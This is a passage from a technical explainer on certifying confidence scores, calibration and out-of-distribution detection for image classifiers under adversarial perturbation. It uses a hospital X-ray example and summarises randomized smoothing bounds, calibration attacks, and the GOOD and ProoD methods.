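To use the radius as a warning, a hospital would have to check how often predictions with a given radius are right for its own diagnosed patients. In the mining town, this check would soon show that most patients with the shadow do not have pneumonia. The hospital would learn this from the diagnoses, and the certificates would stay the same.

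## Certified confidence scores and certified calibration

A hospital can use its own diagnoses to correct a confidence score, which it cannot do with a certified radius. But a corrected score is not much use if a slight change to the image can move it from 0.95 to 0.55. An ordinary certificate does not rule this out, because it covers only the predicted class. Several groups have therefore extended randomized smoothing to certify the score as well as the class.

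### Bounds on an averaged score

Kumar and colleagues average the scores for each class instead of taking a vote. Their smoothed classifier runs the base network on many noisy copies of the image and predicts the class with the highest average score. They prove a bound on how far a perturbation can lower that average.

Their simpler bound needs only the average itself. If e is a lower confidence bound on the average score of a class at x, then at every input within distance R of x,

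average score ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) − R/σ).

Ordinary smoothing uses the same formula for the winning class's share of the votes. With e = 0.95 and σ = 0.25, a perturbation of norm 0.25 reduces the term in brackets from 1.645 to 0.645, so the average score remains at least 0.74. The worst case is a network that scores inputs 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other.

This is very pessimistic for a network whose scores hardly vary. In the X-ray example, the network gives every noisy copy a score of about 0.55. The simpler bound ignores this and allows for the possibility that 55% of the copies scored 1 and 45% scored 0. Kumar and colleagues therefore derive a second bound, which uses the whole distribution of scores:

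1. Draw m noisy copies and record the score of the predicted class on each.
2. Choose a series of levels s₁ < s₂ < … < s_n. For each level, find the share of copies that score at least that much, and subtract √(ln(2/α)/(2m)) to allow for sampling error. With 100,000 copies and an error rate α of 0.001, this allowance is 0.006. Call the result p_j.
3. A perturbation of norm R can reduce the share above level s_j to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_j) − R/σ) at worst.
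4. Multiply each of these reduced shares by the height of its step, s_j − s_{j−1}, where s₀ = 0, and add up the products. The average score cannot fall below this sum.
5. Search for the largest R at which the sum still exceeds a chosen minimum score.

In the worst case, the score now falls in steps along the direction of the perturbation. The table compares the two bounds for σ = 0.25 and a perturbation of norm 0.25, ignoring sampling error.

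| Scores of the noisy copies | Average | Lowest average after perturbation, simpler bound | Lowest average after perturbation, second bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 for all | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 for 80%, 0.5 for 20% | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 1 for 95%, 0 for 5% | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The bounds agree in the last row because those scores already have the worst possible distribution for their average.

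Sampling error matters most for the flat score. With 100,000 copies that all score 0.55, the second bound is 0.55 × Φ(2.50 − R/0.25), which stays above 0.5 up to a distance of about 0.29, compared with about 0.03 for the simpler bound. A million copies would increase the second bound's distance to about 0.39, and unlimited copies would make it infinite.

The same X-ray has a certified radius of 0.95 for its class. For perturbations of size between 0.29 and 0.95, the majority vote is guaranteed not to change, but the average score for "pneumonia" might drop below one half. This can happen because adding one copy with a score of 0 to ten copies with a score of 0.55 brings the average down to one half, even though that copy has only one vote.

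With more than two classes, a class can win with an average score below one half. Kumar and colleagues therefore also certify the margin, the predicted class's score minus that of its closest rival. If the average margin is positive, the predicted class wins. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they certified slightly more images with the margin than with the score. They also certified considerably more images with the second bound than with the simpler one at a radius such as 0.25.

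### A protected score can still be wrong

Kumar and colleagues warn that their method "does not produce any guarantees on the calibration of the underlying model itself". They add that certificates always risk giving users a false sense of confidence.

Temperature scaling shows how serious this limitation is. Dividing the logits by 0.05 raises the X-ray's score from 0.55 to 0.98 and extends the distance at which the second bound keeps the average above 0.5, from 0.29 to about 0.62. The hospital could therefore more than double the guaranteed distance without adding any information about pneumonia to the network.

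The mining town has the opposite problem, because the score there is too high even though nobody has inflated it. If the network's average score for the shadow on the X-ray is 0.95, the simpler bound guarantees a score of at least 0.74 in both places. The guarantee applies whether the estimate is good, as in the city, where 95% of patients with the shadow have pneumonia, or very bad, as in the mining town, where only 10% do.

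### Radii for a classifier that may abstain

A physician may need only a warning when the network is unsure, not an exact score. Däubener and colleagues provide this warning by adding an "uncertain" option to the vote. They choose a measure of uncertainty, such as low confidence, high entropy or a small gap between the two largest class probabilities. Whenever this measure reaches a threshold on a noisy copy, the vote for that copy is "uncertain" instead of a class.

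If a confident class wins the vote, two different failures are possible under a perturbation. The network might become uncertain, or it might confidently name a different class. Let p_A be the winner's share of the votes, p_U the share of "uncertain" and p_B the share of the strongest rival class. Däubener and colleagues derive a radius for each purpose:

R(same class and confident) = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(larger of p_B and p_U)]

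R(same class or uncertain) = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A + p_U) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Suppose σ is 0.25. Without the option of abstaining, 88% of the copies are classified as "pneumonia" and 12% as "no pneumonia", which gives an ordinary radius of 0.29. With the option, 80% are classified as "pneumonia", 5% as "no pneumonia" and 15% as "uncertain". The network then gives the same confident answer within a distance of 0.23, and it does not confidently switch to "no pneumonia" within 0.41. The smaller radius matters if an attacker could overload the physicians with doubtful cases, and the larger one if a confident wrong diagnosis is the main danger.

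Requiring confidence can enlarge the radius as well as shrink it. Suppose the vote is 80% to 20% without abstention, and most of the copies that become uncertain had voted for the losing class. The new shares might be 78% for the winner, 11% for the rival and 11% for "uncertain". The radius then grows from 0.21 to 0.25, because the winner has lost few votes and the remaining votes are split between the rival and "uncertain". With entropy as the measure, Däubener and colleagues observed such an increase for 0.6% to 8.2% of correctly classified images, depending on the network.

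They tested the method on existing networks without retraining them and set each threshold so that accuracy on a validation set fell by at most 1%. The table gives the average change from the ordinary radius for three of these networks.

| Network | Measure of uncertainty | Same class and confident | Same class or uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from Cohen and colleagues | Confidence score | −3.8% | +6.7% |
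| CIFAR-10, from Cohen and colleagues | Gap between top two | −9.0% | +14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, trained to lose confidence near adversarial examples | Confidence score | −9.8% | +17.3% |
| CIFAR-10, trained to lose confidence near adversarial examples | Gap between top two | −11.8% | +20.9% |
| ImageNet, from Cohen and colleagues (σ = 0.25) | Gap between top two | −5.0% | +9.2% |

The 20.93% gain is the largest for any combination of network and measure, and it applies only if "uncertain" counts as a safe answer. A network that called every input uncertain would have the largest possible radius by this standard but would be useless, so the gain is meaningful only when considered with the small loss of accuracy.

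Däubener and colleagues also tested the method on out-of-distribution inputs by giving a CIFAR-10 network 200 images of telephones and keyboards, which belong to none of its ten classes. "Uncertain" won the vote more often than on ordinary test images, and it also came second more often. This is encouraging, but they chose these objects because they differ visibly from the training classes. The theorem also doesn't involve the training data, so it can't guarantee the same result for other unfamiliar images. If a network gives high scores to every noisy copy of an unfamiliar image, no copy counts as a vote for "uncertain", and the image gets a large radius for a confident wrong answer.

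### Attacks on calibration

Calibration is how well scores match outcomes across many patients, and a guarantee for one score does not establish it. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) shows that an attacker can ruin calibration without changing any predicted class. A hospital that monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack, even if it used the scores to decide which X-rays a physician should check. If the hospital also monitors calibration, the attacker could force it to withdraw a network that still classifies correctly.

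Emde and colleagues tried four attacks that shift the scores. The table shows the expected calibration error before any attack and after the most damaging one, for networks with standard training and with robust training, which uses adversarially perturbed images.

| Data set and largest change per pixel | Training | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 3.06% | 18.79% |
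| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Robust | 20.69% | 25.59% |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | Standard | 3.70% | 47.23% |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | Robust | 9.03% | 13.54% |

For the standard ImageNet network, the average gap between confidence score and accuracy grew from less than 4 percentage points to 47. The gap grew less for the robustly trained networks, although it was larger to begin with.

An attack gives only a lower limit on the possible damage. To find an upper limit, Emde and colleagues combine two certificates for each test image. One proves that the predicted class cannot change within a radius R, and the other gives the predicted class's lowest and highest possible scores within that radius. Both come from randomized smoothing, and the score limits are those of Kumar and colleagues. In a check on 500 CIFAR-10 images, the bound that uses the distribution of scores gave narrower intervals throughout.

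### The worst possible Brier score

The easier quantity to certify is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome. Let c_n be 1 if prediction n is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let z_n be its confidence score. For N test inputs,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c_n − z_n)².

The Brier score, for which lower values are better, depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A network that always gives a confidence score of 0.5 and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25, whereas a network that is always right with a confidence score of 1 has a Brier score of 0.

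Suppose that the certificates confine the score of prediction n to the interval from l_n to u_n. The class cannot change within the radius, so c_n is fixed and the attacker controls only z_n. Each term of the sum contains a different score, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. For a correct prediction, the term is (1 − z_n)², which is largest at the lowest allowed score, l_n. For a wrong prediction, it is z_n², which is largest at the highest allowed score, u_n. The worst possible Brier score is therefore

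(1/N) × [Σ over correct predictions of (1 − l_n)² + Σ over wrong predictions of u_n²].

Take two X-rays. The network classifies one correctly, with a score that perturbations can move between 0.6 and 0.9, and the other wrongly, with a score between 0.5 and 0.8. The worst case is 0.6 for the correct prediction and 0.8 for the wrong one, which gives

(0.4² + 0.8²) / 2 = (0.16 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.40.

If the scores without an attack are 0.8 and 0.6, the Brier score is 0.20, so an attacker could at most double it. Emde and colleagues found increases of similar size on ImageNet. At a radius of 0.25, the worst possible Brier score was about twice the original for networks with little smoothing noise, and less than 1.5 times the original for networks with more. However, the networks with more noise had worse Brier scores at small radii.

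The formula is exact for the given intervals. If the intervals are wider than the range the scores can reach, the result is conservative. Each interval also has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, but a few false intervals would hardly change an average over thousands of images.

### The worst possible calibration error

The expected calibration error is harder to bound because it groups predictions into bins. Within a bin, a score that is too low can cancel out one that is too high. An attacker can avoid this cancellation by moving a score across the edge of a bin, so the scores that maximise the Brier score do not always maximise the calibration error.

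The same two X-rays illustrate this. The bins in the earlier table run from 0.5 to 0.6, from 0.6 to 0.9 and from 0.9 to 1, and a score on an edge counts in the higher bin. In the worst case for the Brier score, the correct prediction has a score of 0.6, which is 0.4 too low, and the wrong prediction has a score of 0.8, which is 0.8 too high. Both scores are in the middle bin, so the errors partly cancel, leaving a calibration error of (0.8 − 0.4)/2 = 0.20. If the wrong prediction's score drops to just under 0.6, it is less misleading, but it is now alone in the lowest bin. Nothing cancels, and the calibration error rises to (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.50.

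The attacker therefore has to choose a bin and a score for every image. Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each image n and bin m, a variable a_{n,m} is 1 if the image is in the bin and 0 otherwise, and z_{n,m} is the score that the image would have there. The program is then to maximise

(1/N) × Σ over bins m of |Σ over images n of a_{n,m} × (c_n − z_{n,m})|

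under three conditions:

- every image is in exactly one bin;
- its score lies within both the certified interval and the limits of the bin;
- no image is in a bin that its certified interval does not reach.

With 2,000 images and 15 bins, there are 30,000 yes-or-no variables. The solver first spreads each image evenly over all the bins. It then alternates between adjusting the assignments and adjusting the scores, with growing penalties for breaking the conditions, until each image is in one bin. The solver takes less than two minutes for 7,000 images and 15 bins.

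In the experiments of Emde and colleagues, the solver always converged. But the problem isn't convex, so the solution may not be the true maximum, and they call the result an approximate certified calibration error. They run the solver from several starting points and keep the largest value. Another method, which maximizes a smoothed version of the calibration error, gave values up to about 0.2 lower, so a search can greatly underestimate the maximum.

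An incomplete search finds a value that is too low and so understates what an attacker could do, whereas a certificate should err only by overstating it. Intervals that are too wide push the value up, and nobody knows which effect is larger in a given case. The Brier bound does not have this problem and is the sounder of the two guarantees.

### Training for certified calibration

Emde and colleagues also tried to improve the bound by training. They took smoothed CIFAR-10 networks that had already been trained for robustness and trained them further on images perturbed to worsen either the Brier score or the calibration error. As a control, they continued the ordinary robust training. For each radius, the table shows the approximate certified calibration error, in percent, of the best network among those whose certified accuracy was within three percentage points of the highest.

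| Further training | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.20 | Radius 0.50 | Radius 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.90 | 27.83 | 49.30 | 56.36 |
| Ordinary robust training | 9.99 | 27.15 | 42.72 | 51.71 |
| Against a worse Brier score | 9.97 | 27.07 | 41.32 | 52.13 |
| Against a worse calibration error | 10.06 | 27.22 | 42.16 | 47.08 |

At radius 1.0, the figure fell from 56.36% to 47.08%. But ordinary further training alone brought it down to 51.71%, so the new method accounts for only about half of the reduction. At radii of 0.05 and 0.20, the method did no better than ordinary further training. On ImageNet, it improved on the starting networks by only one or two percentage points for most radii.

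Even the improved figure is a weak guarantee. If the solver's answer is right, an attacker who can change each image by up to 1.0 in norm could still create a gap of 47 percentage points between confidence scores and accuracy. The figure also excludes every image whose predicted class lacks a certificate at that radius. At radius 1.0, these networks correctly classify and certify only 35% to 38% of test images.

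Among the networks that Emde and colleagues tested, those with higher certified accuracy tended to have better certified calibration at small radii but worse certified calibration at large radii. They suggest that a wide gap between the top two class scores helps a network keep the same prediction under large perturbations but can also make it overconfident. They did not test this explanation.

### Whether robust training improves calibration

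Robust training aims to keep the predicted class stable, but it also changes the confidence scores. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 robust networks with conventionally trained networks of the same architectures. The robust networks consistently gave lower scores to their wrong predictions. Emde and colleagues cite this work as evidence that robust networks are better calibrated, but in their own test on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, calibration error was 20.69% with robust training and 3.06% without it.

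The findings are compatible, because a network can avoid overconfidence by giving scores that are too low. Calibration requires scores to match accuracy, so a network that gives scores of 0.7 is equally miscalibrated whether it is right 90% or 50% of the time. Grabinski and colleagues note that robust networks are not always better calibrated, especially on unperturbed images.

They do report average calibration errors on CIFAR-10 that strongly favour robust training, at 0.19 compared with 0.67 for conventional networks. But these figures cannot be ordinary expected calibration errors, because an overconfident network's calibration error is at most its error rate, and conventional networks misclassify well under 10% of CIFAR-10 images. The 0.67 therefore doesn't contradict the 3.06% that Emde and colleagues found.

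Another result from Emde and colleagues supports this reading. One of their four attacks raised the score of every prediction, right or wrong. This increased the standard ImageNet network's calibration error from 3.70% to 23.72%, but reduced the robust network's from 9.03% to 0.91%, as one would expect if the robust network's scores had been too low.

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, offer an explanation. They consider two classes and unlimited training data, so that epistemic uncertainty plays no part. If the true share of the first class at an input is z, standard training with log loss leads to a score of z. In robust training, the attacker lowers the score of whichever class is correct by some amount β, and the training loss becomes

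−z × log(score − β) − (1 − z) × log(1 − score − β).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

score = z − β × (2z − 1).

If 90% of patients with a given image have pneumonia and β is 0.2, the best score is 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.74. The best score is below 0.9 because a score of 0.9 for "pneumonia" would leave only 0.1 for "no pneumonia". An attacker could push that to zero, making the log loss infinite for the 10% of patients without pneumonia. If half the patients have pneumonia, the best score is still 0.5. Robust training therefore pulls scores towards one half and makes clear cases look more ambiguous than they are.

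The derivation assumes that training reaches a balance between network and attacker, which real training may not do. Tests on existing networks nevertheless agree with its result. On unperturbed images, 14 of 15 robust CIFAR-10 networks and 7 of 8 robust ImageNet networks were underconfident. The most underconfident network classified 86% of images correctly, but its confidence scores averaged about 39 percentage points lower.

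This makes the networks harder to push into overconfidence. Attacks designed to raise their scores increased the number of overconfident networks from 2 to 9 out of 23. Ledda and colleagues conclude that robust training protects scores without a special defence. The protection is partial, since one ImageNet network ended up overconfident by 28 percentage points, and stronger attacks might increase overconfidence further.

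Underconfidence is easier to correct after training, by rescaling the scores with a temperature, than to prevent. *RobustBench* (2020), a public collection of robust networks and test results, found that the best temperature was below one for most networks trained against changes bounded in each pixel, so their scores needed raising. Rescaling greatly narrowed the calibration gap between these and standard networks but did not close it. Some networks trained against ℓ2 perturbations were better calibrated than standard ones before rescaling, but not after. Robust training therefore changes the usual error from overconfidence to underconfidence, and there is little evidence that it improves calibration on ordinary images once both kinds of network have been rescaled.

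Miscalibration can also create a false impression of robustness. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the measured robustness of several overconfident networks dropped significantly when the attacker first rescaled their scores. Certificates based on votes avoid this problem because rescaling the scores does not change the votes.

Suppose the city hospital trains a robust network, rescales the scores using its own diagnosed patients, and proves that no small perturbation can raise the calibration error on its test images above 5%. Unlike a certified radius, this figure depends on true labels, so it does indicate how far the scores can be trusted in the city. It is still an average, and it cannot show whether a score of 0.55 comes from an ambiguous image or from too little training data. Telling these apart requires repeated labels. The proof also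 covers only the city's images and diagnoses. In the mining town, the same network's scores are far too high even on unperturbed images, and limiting the effect of perturbations does not correct them.

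## Certified low confidence on unfamiliar inputs

The city hospital's network may also receive images unlike anything in its training data, such as a child's X-ray or a photograph of a hand. Researchers often use such out-of-distribution inputs to test estimates of epistemic uncertainty, because they can't compute the regret E*(x) for a single image but can easily collect pictures that belong to none of a network's classes. For example, *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) compares methods by how well they distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers, other objects and random noise.

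The usual requirement is that the network spread its probability evenly over the classes when an input is unfamiliar. Under log loss, a score of 0.5 for "pneumonia" has an expected loss of 1 bit whatever the true share is, so the regret cannot exceed 1 bit, compared with 3.43 bits in the mining town. But an even spread is a precaution and does not estimate p*(y|x). It also discards good answers if the network classifies the unfamiliar inputs well.

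### Overconfidence far from the training data

Standard networks do the opposite of what this precaution requires, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network consists of units that output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. The proof then has four steps:

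1. Take almost any input and multiply all its values by a growing factor α.
2. The regions are convex and finite in number, so the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
3. In that region, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless the rates are tied, one logit pulls ahead and its lead grows without limit.
4. The softmax function turns this growing lead into a score that approaches 1.

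If the lead is 0.5 × α, the score is 0.62 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20. Temperature scaling only moves the problem to larger α. If we divide the logits by 10, the score reaches 0.99995 at α = 200 instead.

Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested the effect on networks trained on four image sets. They multiplied random noise by the smallest factor that produced a score of 99.9%, typically about 8 for CIFAR-10. Then they moved every pixel back into the permitted range. For each image set, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still had scores above 95%.

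They also trained networks to give low scores to noise images, even after an attack on those images. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average score on attacked noise from 1.00 to 0.11. But multiplying the noise by a large factor, typically about 45, still produced a score of 0.999. They concluded that only a different architecture could solve the problem.

### A guarantee far from the data

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, provided one. Their model, called CCU, combines the classifier with two estimates of how common an input is: its density among familiar images, p_in(x), and its density among unfamiliar ones, p_out(x). If both kinds are equally frequent overall and there are K classes,

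score = [classifier's score × p_in(x) + (1/K) × p_out(x)] / [p_in(x) + p_out(x)]

Each density is a sum of bell curves, and the curves for unfamiliar images are at least twice as wide as those for familiar ones. Far from the data, the narrow curves fall toward zero much faster than the wide ones, so the score approaches 1/K whatever the classifier outputs.

An example with a single measurement has one curve of each kind, both centred at 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Even if the classifier always gives "pneumonia" a score of 1, the combined score is 0.83 at the centre, 0.65 at a distance of 2 and 0.502 at a distance of 4. Meinke and Hein derive a formula for the distance from the training data beyond which the score is within a chosen margin of 1/K.

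They also bound the score within a ball. Let b be the highest value that p_in can take in the ball, divided by the lowest value of p_out. Then

score ≤ (1/K) × (1 + K × b) / (1 + b)

With ten classes, a limit of 11% requires b to be at most about 0.011. To test the bound, Meinke and Hein drew 200 noise images for each of five image sets and found the largest ball around each noise image in which CCU's score was guaranteed not to exceed 1.1 times the even score. They then attacked other detectors inside those balls. On CIFAR-10, the attacks pushed a standard network's score above its median for real photographs in every case. CCU was the only method that withstood the attacks on all five image sets. CCU's error rate on CIFAR-10 was 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for the standard network.

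However, random noise is an easy case. A photograph of an unfamiliar animal is much closer to the training data, and sums of bell curves are too crude to distinguish it from photographs of familiar things.

### Interval bound propagation

Certificates for such photographs have to come from the network itself. Testing alone is not enough, as attacks have shown. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) used changes of up to 8/255 per pixel to attack existing detectors, including several designed to resist attack. Almost all the detectors did worse than random guessing. Some earlier evaluations had attacked only the classifier, not the detector.

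Interval bound propagation calculates the range of values that each unit in the network can take when every pixel may change by up to ε. If a layer computes W × z + b, and W⁺ and W⁻ contain its positive and negative weights, then

upper bound = W⁺ × (upper bound of z) + W⁻ × (lower bound of z) + b

lower bound = W⁺ × (lower bound of z) + W⁻ × (upper bound of z) + b

A ReLU then replaces any negative bound with 0. The following tiny network has two pixels, two hidden units and two classes:

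1. The pixels are 0.5 and 0.4, and ε is 0.1. The first pixel therefore lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. Hidden unit h₁ is twice the first pixel minus the second. Its upper bound is 2 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9, and its lower bound is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3.
3. Hidden unit h₂ is the second pixel minus the first, which lies between −0.3 and 0.1. After the ReLU, the range is 0 to 0.1.
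4. The logits are 2h₁ + 2h₂ for "pneumonia" and h₁ for "no pneumonia". Their difference is h₁ + 2h₂, which is at most 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1.
5. The score for "pneumonia" is therefore at most 1/(1 + e^(−1.1)), or 0.75, anywhere in the ball.

The score at the original input is 0.65, and the true maximum in the ball is 0.71. The bound is higher because it assumes that h₁ and h₂ reach their maxima together, although h₁ is largest when the first pixel is bright and h₂ when it is dark. This slack accumulates from layer to layer, so the method works best with shallow networks. Step 4 bounds the difference between the logits directly. Bounding each logit separately would give 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7, because h₁ would count as 0.9 in one logit and 0.3 in the other.

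An ordinary robustness certificate uses these intervals to prove that the winning class stays ahead. Here they prove that no class gets far ahead. Let D_kl be the upper bound on the logit of class k minus that of class l, with D_kk = 0. Then

score of class k ≤ 1 / Σ_l exp(−D_kl)

The largest of these values over all classes bounds the confidence score. With ten classes, if every logit difference is at most 1, the score is at most 1/(1 + 9/e), or about 23%. If the differences can reach 5, the bound is 94%, which is too high to be useful.

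These bounds also limit the regret. If no logit difference among the ten classes exceeds 1, every class has a probability of at least 1/(1 + 9e), or about 4%. The log loss then cannot exceed 4.7 bits for any label, compared with 3.3 bits for an even spread.

### Training on the bound

A network with ordinary training has very large values of D_kl, so the bound is useless unless training reduces them. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, introduced such a training method, called GOOD. It requires training outliers, which are pictures that stand in for unfamiliar inputs. They used 50 million small photographs from the internet. The training loss is the usual log loss on the familiar images plus, for each outlier,

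log(1 + D²/2), where D is the largest D_kl in the ball around the outlier.

The logarithm is necessary because D is very large at the start of training. If D is 1,000, the loss is about 13, whereas D²/2 would be 500,000 and would overwhelm the rest of the training.

Some of the 50 million outlier photographs still showed animals and vehicles of the kinds in CIFAR-10, even after Bitterwolf and colleagues had removed the CIFAR images themselves. A network can give such outliers a low score throughout a ball only by also lowering its scores for real CIFAR-10 images. One version of the method, GOOD-80, therefore sorts the outliers in each training batch by their loss and applies the bound only to the 80% with the lowest loss. For the other 20%, it penalises a high score only on the image itself, not on its neighbours.

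One example is a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A standard network gave it a high score. A network trained to give outliers low scores, but without a guaranteed bound, gave it a low score until an attack changed the pixels by up to 0.01. GOOD-80 guarantees a score below 22.7% for every such change, and the lowest possible score for a ten-class network is 10%.

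Bitterwolf and colleagues summarise performance with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random familiar image has a higher score than a random unfamiliar one. To calculate the guaranteed AUROC, they replace the unfamiliar image's score with its proven upper bound.

| Familiar images and method | Change per pixel | Accuracy | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
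| Handwritten digits (MNIST), GOOD-100 | 0.3 | 98.7% | Clothing | 1.000 | 0.780 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), GOOD-100 | 0.3 | 98.7% | Letters | 0.990 | 0.033 |
| House numbers (SVHN), GOOD-100 | 0.03 | 96.3% | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10, GOOD-80 | 0.01 | 90.1% | CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.423 |
| CIFAR-10, GOOD-100 | 0.01 | 90.1% | CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.542 |

The guarantee is nearly perfect for house numbers, which look nothing like the photographs in CIFAR-10. It is almost useless for letters, although the network separates unaltered letters from digits very well despite being trained without letters. Part of this weakness may be unavoidable. Tramèr and colleagues turned digits into other digits with changes of 0.4 per pixel, so changes of 0.3 may turn some letters into digits, and those images should get high scores.

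The last two rows show the drawback of including the hardest outliers. GOOD-100 has the better guarantee, but its score of 0.843 on unaltered photographs is worse than a standard network's. A detector that ranked images at random would score 0.5, and no attacker could lower that, so the guarantee of 0.423 is valuable only in combination with the score of 0.856 on unaltered images.

GOOD loses little accuracy because its bounds apply only around outliers. Certifying the predicted class around familiar images reduces accuracy more. Networks that used interval bounds for that purpose reached only 71.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

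### A separate detector

GOOD needs a bound for every pair of classes, and its networks must be shallow. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, report that their attempts to train it on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 never reached 25% accuracy. Their own method, ProoD, moves the proof to a small separate network, the detector, which estimates the probability q that an image is familiar. The classifier can then be any network. For K classes,

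score = classifier's score × q + (1 − q)/K

An attacker might drive the classifier's score to 1, but interval bounds limit how far q can rise. If q is at most 0.1 throughout a ball and there are ten classes, the combined score is at most 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19 in that ball.

ProoD also prevents the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for distant inputs. The detector's last layer has only negative weights, and the values entering it are never negative. If these values grow as the input moves away, the detector's output falls without limit, q approaches 0 and the score approaches 1/K. The values grew in every case Meinke and colleagues checked.

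The table compares networks trained on CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar images show house numbers, and each pixel can change by up to 0.01. "Outlier training" means training a network to give outliers low confidence scores, without bounding those scores.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, after attack | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0% | 0.938 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Outlier training | 94.9% | 0.973 | 0.000 | 0 |
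| GOOD-80 | 87.4% | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |

ProoD keeps the accuracy of the standard network. Its guarantee is better than GOOD's here, but GOOD did better against actual attacks. The true worst case lies between the last two columns, so we can't tell from the table which method is more robust. ProoD's two figures are almost equal, so a tighter proof method would gain very little.

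ProoD's guarantee comes from the detector, while its good results on unaltered images come mainly from the classifier. On its own, the detector has a guaranteed AUROC of 0.656 but reaches only 0.726 on unaltered images. The guarantee weakens on harder tasks, falling to 0.173 with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one. When the familiar set is larger photographs of nine groups of animals, the guaranteed AUROC is 0.575 for unfamiliar images of flowers and 0.674 for aircraft.

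A hospital that uses a detector must also choose a threshold below which it sends images to a physician. If the threshold accepts 95% of familiar X-rays, the hospital would want a proven limit on the share of unfamiliar images that an attacker could push past it. Meinke and colleagues found that no existing method, including theirs, could prove a useful limit.

### Networks and noise with random elements

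GOOD and ProoD train networks to have tight bounds. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) certifies networks that weren't trained to make certification easier. Its method also covers networks with random weights and inputs with random noise. It aims to prove that the average score of every class stays below a limit for every noise distribution in a stated family.

Finding the highest possible score is an optimisation problem in which each layer's output must match the next layer's input. Berrada and colleagues replace this requirement with a penalty for mismatches, which splits the problem into a small one for each layer. Any choice of penalty functions gives a valid upper bound, so a program can search for the functions that give the lowest bound. Their exact treatment of the softmax layer takes time proportional to 3^K for K classes, which is feasible for ten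 classes (3^10 = 59,049) but not for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

For a CIFAR-10 network that randomly switches units off, Berrada and colleagues raised the guaranteed AUROC on CIFAR-100 images from 0 to 0.295. The guarantee allowed changes of only 0.001 per pixel, about a quarter of one brightness level. In another test, they gave a digit classifier letters with independent random noise of up to 0.04 per pixel. Assuming worst-case noise gave a guarantee of 0.054, while using the noise's distribution gave 0.232. They warn that a guarantee based on a noise distribution can overstate reliability if that distribution is wrong.

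### When detection can be learned

All these methods assume that a detector can learn to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when this is possible. They count detection as learnable if a learner trained only on familiar examples approaches the lowest achievable error as the examples accumulate, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in a given collection.

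The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that no algorithm can learn from familiar examples to detect unfamiliar ones for all pairs of distributions. If some unfamiliar inputs look exactly like familiar ones, the best threshold depends on how common the unfamiliar inputs are, which cannot be learned from familiar examples. Detection can fail even without this overlap, because a new X-ray that matches no training image could be an unfamiliar kind or a familiar kind that the sample happened to miss. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is still possible when unfamiliar images differ clearly in both content and style.

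Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper by showing that the absence of overlap is not enough to make detection learnable, even if the number of examples needed may differ from one distribution to another. Detection does become learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than a fixed distance τ from all familiar ones. Their general procedure accepts an input only if no situation consistent with the training data would make it unfamiliar. With this separation, it accepts any input within τ of a training example.

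Suppose familiar blood values are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and unfamiliar ones are always more than 1 away from that range. A detector that accepts values within 1 of any training patient's value never accepts an unfamiliar value. It also accepts every familiar value if each of the ten unit intervals contains a training patient's value. With 100 patients, the chance that any interval is empty is below 0.03%. A small colour image has 3,072 dimensions, and no training set could fill that space so densely. Practical detectors must therefore rely on patterns in the data, which the theorem does not cover.

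### Dependence on the training outliers

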